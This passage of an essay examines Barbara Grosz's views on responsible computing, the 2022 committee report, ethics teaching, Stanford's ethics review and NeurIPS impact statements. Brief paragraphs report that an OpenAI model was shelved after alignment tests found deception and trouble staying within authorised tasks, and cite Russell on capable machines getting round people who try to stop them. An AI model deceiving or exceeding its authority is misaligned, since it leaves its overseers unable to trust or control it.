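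Grosz also worried that social chatbots would affect how people communicate with one another. She raised this in half a sentence in 2018, without evidence, and there is still little evidence that tests it directly. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. But lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so the survey can't show that chatbots make people lonely. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, which suggests that few had replaced their friends entirely.

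The courts may produce more detailed evidence. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The allegations are unproven, but they relate to Grosz's 2018 request that developers examine the claims they make about their systems as well as the systems themselves.

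### "Dumb systems" and capable ones

In 2019 Grosz told Harvard Magazine that people should stop thinking about robots taking over. She considered "dumb systems that people think are smart" a greater danger than intelligent ones that recognise what they can't do.

A poor system does little damage until people rely on it. Grosz gave Ford the example of Tesla, which could have described its cars as having driver assistance but chose the name Autopilot. Some drivers believed the name and had accidents. Such harm was already happening, whereas she thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the flexibility of a human mind, was very far off. She called the focus on it "ethically dangerous" because it distracted people from present problems. She thought it would be harmful to stop AI research until every long-term threat had been dealt with, though she didn't oppose work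 on safe design.

People who fear capable systems have a different concern. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine with the wrong objective becomes more dangerous as it becomes more competent, because it gets better at achieving that objective and at getting round people who try to stop it. Such a machine could do harm even if nobody overestimated its abilities.

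The self-knowledge Grosz wants AI systems to have is a safeguard when a system is trying to help, but it could make a system with bad aims more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues note that a failed step in a cyberattack can give the attacker away, so an agent that could predict its failures would be more useful to a criminal. They think the poor self-knowledge of current models limits some of the risk from systems with bad aims.

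In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A model that exceeds its authority may be capable of the extra work, so the ability rule wouldn't stop it, since that rule covers a system's abilities but not its permissions.

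Grosz's comparison changes two things at once, because it sets weak systems that people overrate against capable systems that stay within their limits. The weak systems may be the more dangerous of the two, but the comparison doesn't show how dangerous capable systems are when they exceed their limits.

In 2019 she could reasonably have answered that no such system existed and that overrated ones were already hurting people. Overrated systems still hurt people, but after GPT-6.1 Astra it is much harder to maintain that no such system exists. She also told Ford that whether AI leads to disaster depends on what developers choose to build, how they test it and what they claim for it, and the episode supports this. In this case OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself.

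## Who is asked to act, and the evidence that it works

When a developer sets the standard, runs the tests and makes the decision, much depends on that developer's conscience. The committee that Grosz chaired wanted more people to share the responsibility. In its 2022 report, it assigned duties to researchers, universities, funders and publishers, and concluded that governments have to act too.

### From three conclusions to a working project

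The committee's first conclusion was that responsible computing researchers have to examine the ethical and social effects of their work and find ways to deal with them. It also concluded that researchers must involve the full range of stakeholders, using methods already proven effective for understanding how a technology affects a society. Third, it concluded that people will use computing responsibly only if governments regulate it.

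The committee made eight recommendations, most of them in several parts. Suppose a university team wants a grant to study how software should dispatch a ride-hailing company's cars. Under recommendation 1.1, the team would include someone who knows how people in outlying districts travel and someone trained in ethics. Under recommendation 5.1, its proposal would discuss unequal waiting times alongside the description of the algorithm. The committee advised funders against requiring a separate ethics section, because that would treat ethics as an add-on.

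Once the work began, the team might notice that requests from the edge of the city were falling and wonder whether people there had given up. Under Recommendation 4.1, the university would provide advisers to help with such questions. The service would be modelled on the statistical consulting centre, where a researcher can talk to a statistician while large changes to a project are still easy. The committee said it was not asking for another central body to review research designs.

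Under recommendation 1.3, the team would report the software's limits if other researchers were likely to adopt it, for instance that it had been tried in only one crowded city. The committee meant this to apply to data sets and language models too. Under recommendation 6, a conference would judge the team's paper partly on how it handled these issues, and give the team room to discuss them within the normal page limit. Under recommendation 7, researchers who build systems should follow established good practice, which includes judging success by more than accuracy or speed. Recommendation 8 would encourage the team to advise a city council that was thinking of buying the software. The committee noted that government agencies had adopted face recognition and parole software and discovered serious bias only afterwards.

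When Grosz presented the report on 2 May 2022, she stressed that nobody expected computer scientists to become experts in ethics, psychology or sociology (Hunter, 2022, *CSTB Releases Report Fostering Responsible Computing Research*). This makes the duties more reasonable, but it also means somebody has to find and pay the experts. A small college may not have a philosopher who knows about software, so the committee wanted professional societies to help researchers find advisers elsewhere.

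Fondazione Bassetti (2022), writing from the European tradition of responsible innovation, objected that the report deals with how people do research and ignores what the research is for. That is a little unfair, since the committee asks funders in recommendation 2.2 to invest in research for the social good and leaves governments and civil society to decide what counts as good. But a team could follow nearly all of the committee's advice and still build something nobody needed, whereas Grosz, in her own statements, keeps asking which systems people should build at all.

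The committee admitted that there was "little if any empirical data" on whether its measures work. It relied mostly on its members' expertise, its invited speakers and a few promising early efforts.

### What student approval can show

Some of the evidence on teaching comes from Embedded EthiCS. In its three-semester pilot, which began in spring 2017, philosophers added sessions to 14 Harvard courses, from introductory computer science to robotics. In each course, the philosopher and the professor chose an ethical problem related to the technical material. The philosopher then taught one or two classes on it and designed an assignment.

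Grosz and colleagues surveyed the students afterwards. In every course surveyed, at least 80% of those who answered found the session interesting. Opinion was more divided on whether it had helped them think more clearly about the moral issues, which is closer to the programme's purpose. All the respondents in a course on data systems agreed it had, but only 60% of those in the introduction to AI did.

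According to Grosz's slides, the programme had reached 47 courses and 9,500 students by spring 2023. This growth is good evidence that professors will give up class time for ethics and that philosophers can learn enough computing to teach it.

None of this shows that the students design better systems. A student can enjoy a class on privacy and forget it by the next problem set. The students in the "money team" exercise had been outraged by Facebook's experiment when they discussed it two days earlier, and they would probably have rated that discussion highly.

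That exercise suggests a better test. Several months after a session, researchers could give students a technical brief that doesn't mention ethics, count how many raise the ethical problem unprompted, and compare them with a similar group who never had the session. Grosz and her co-authors recognised the gap in 2018, when they called it a hypothesis that repeated sessions would make ethical thinking a habit. They wanted to follow students into their careers. Her 2023 slides still list methods of assessment among the programme's current and future joint projects.

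Researchers at the University of Toronto have tested part of the hypothesis. As Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) recount in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Horton and colleagues asked first-year students how interested they were in ethics and how confident they felt dealing with ethical problems. Scores rose after an ethics session in a technical course. In a follow-up study, several sessions in one semester raised students' confidence no more than one did. Scores fell between semesters, and a new session brought them back to their earlier level.

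These results support repeating the sessions, but they count against the Harvard team's expectation that the effects would compound. At Toronto, each new session made up for what students had lost, leaving them roughly where they had been before. The scores also measure only what students say about themselves.

A broader survey, *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), found that students who had taken ethics courses were more confident in their ability to bring about change. They were also more likely to think that technology can solve social problems, which is awkward for a programme meant to teach students when not to build something. The survey can't show that the courses caused either difference, because students who choose an ethics course may already differ from those who don't.

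Who teaches the session may matter too. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) raises the worry that a visiting philosopher makes ethics look like somebody else's job. The Harvard team had tried to prevent this by having the professor attend the session and count the assignment towards the course grade. Both measures seem sensible, but the pilot didn't compare courses with and without them.

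The most important question is still whether students use ethical reasoning in their later technical work. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) lists this as a question that researchers have yet to test for courses in the theory of computing.

### A review with money attached

For research projects, the most informative trial is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020. Researchers who apply for certain AI grants must describe their project's risks to society and explain what they will do about them. After the funder chooses proposals on merit, at least two panel members read each one, usually one who knows the field and one from a different discipline. They can approve the proposal or ask for changes, and the funder withholds the money until the review is complete.

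Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a tutoring project whose researchers wanted to build AI systems that would keep students learning over the long term. The panel saw that a system rewarded for keeping students might concentrate on those who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. The ride-hailing app that stops serving the edge of the city has the same fault, but here the panel found it before anyone had built the system. The researchers promised to test the software with different groups of students and to work with experts on fairness in education.

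The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year, six large and 35 small. It sent all the large ones and ten of the small ones back for further answers. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. These researchers had just been told to look for risks themselves, so this is a strong argument for asking outsiders.

In a survey about the small grants, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design. Interviews with 16 of them suggest a smaller effect. Four could name a concrete change, including one who had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Six more expected the review to shape projects that had barely begun. Another said the panel's concerns might have changed the design, but the team had already collected the data in question. This is only one case, but it illustrates the problem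 Grosz warns about.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this evidence. They didn't measure what researchers thought beforehand, and some had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, which could mean that its coaching worked or that its standards were low. In one project, on detecting stress at work, the team addressed the risk of employers spying on staff partly by promising to explain its privacy protections in every paper, but an employer who wanted to spy could ignore those explanations.

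According to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission signed by people who run the review, it had covered more than 160 proposals by November 2024. One project's researchers were developing software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples on the review's form made them realise that someone could use the software to find poisons. They consulted officials, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. An early review can evidently uncover a serious danger, even if nobody yet knows how to deal with it.

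The committee recommended that funders learn from the Stanford review, which provides the best evidence for considering ethics early. But Stanford asks for a separate ethics statement, which the committee advised against, and has a central panel read it.

### The NeurIPS statements

Separate statements achieved less at NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences. In 2020 its organisers required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. The rule applied to more than 9,000 submissions, according to *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), and most authors were new to the task. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the official guidance as limited.

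*AI Ethics Statements* (2021), an analysis of the statements in that year's papers, found that authors tended to discuss benefits more than harms. This is hardly surprising, since they had finished the research and wanted the conference to accept it, and an honest account of the dangers could only give a reviewer something to object to. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that funders tend to ask about public benefit, so grant applicants also have little incentive to mention harm.

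The conference did back up its rule with some review. The organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, rejected four of them and accepted seven with conditions. But this affected very few authors, and in 2021 the conference moved to a checklist on which authors state whether they have considered possible negative effects.

Researchers at Stanford also played down their risks at first, so the organisers changed the form to require a plan for each risk. The Stanford scheme had other advantages over the one at NeurIPS: a panel replied to what people wrote, the grant depended on the outcome, and most projects could still change. Comparing the two schemes can't show which of these differences mattered most, or whether the committee's preferred arrangement, with ethics addressed throughout the proposal, would do better than either.

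### What employers reward

Even excellent training may do little if employers reward something else. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. On average, respondents ranked pay first in importance among six listed considerations and ethical concerns last. One wrote that they were ready to take an internship "from Satan if it means I don't go homeless".

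The survey then gave people examples of harmful conduct by companies they had applied to. Among those who had expressed some concern about such conduct, 55% said they were now less likely to apply. The researchers consider this low, but a few lines of text had apparently given more than half of these people second thoughts. Their answers don't show whether they acted on those doubts.

Nearly all the respondents whose degree requirements the researchers checked had to take some form of ethics teaching. Students without it might have cared even less, so this doesn't prove that the teaching failed. The sample was also small and self-selected. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that ethics classes alone will change the industry.

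Once hired, an engineer may find that doing the right thing requires a personal sacrifice. In one Embedded EthiCS session, students imagined they were developers deciding whether to redesign their company's website for disabled people, even if they might have to do the work in their own time. Other engineers see a problem but lack the power to fix it, and have to persuade someone who can. Grosz and her co-authors hoped that graduates would know how to argue for ethical choices with the people they work for. This is easier with colleagues who agree, and there may be more of them than students think. In the survey, 22% said they would be strongly concerned about working for a company that violated privacy, but they estimated that only 1% of people in their field felt the same.

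The committee's third conclusion answers the objection better. Suppose two ride-hailing companies compete in the city with ten cars each. If one decides on its own to serve half the requests from the edge, it completes 36 trips an hour while its rival completes 40, and its managers will soon ask why. If the city requires both companies to do the same, neither is at a disadvantage, and the engineer who wanted to serve the edge no longer has to win an argument about profit.

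The committee didn't say what such rules should contain, because its terms of reference kept its recommendations away from direct regulation. It asked researchers to help governments by disclosing the limits of their work and warning of possible harm. To change incentives within research, it also asked universities to count work on ethical and social effects in promotion decisions, and companies to do the same in performance reviews. This would help a professor who wants to study bias, but it gives little protection to an engineer whose bonus depends on advertising revenue.

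### The National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that paid for the report, was also the funder best placed to act on it. The CHIPS and Science Act, passed the same year as the report, in 2022, directs NSF to include ethical, social, safety and security considerations in merit review, its process for deciding what to fund. This is close to the committee's fifth recommendation, though the timing doesn't show that the report influenced the law.

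Two years later, NSF was still collecting ideas for how to build these considerations into its instructions and reviews. It sought public replies to its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* by 13 December 2024. The Stanford group suggested a fairly simple change. Applicants already have to describe how their work could benefit society, so NSF could ask in the same place how it might do harm.

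NSF and philanthropic partners also awarded more than $18 million to 44 research teams in the first round of a programme on the responsible design, development and deployment of technologies. A second call, with a July 2025 deadline, covered AI, biotechnology and disaster prevention.

Such grants fit the committee's second recommendation, that funders support projects of this kind. But they go to people who already want to work on responsible technology. A requirement in ordinary merit review would also reach applicants who have never considered the subject. Stanford made its own review compulsory mainly to reach such people.

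The committee asked funders to evaluate their new requirements after about five years, once at least one round of grants had passed. Even a funder that adopted the requirements as soon as the report came out would not reach that point until 2027.
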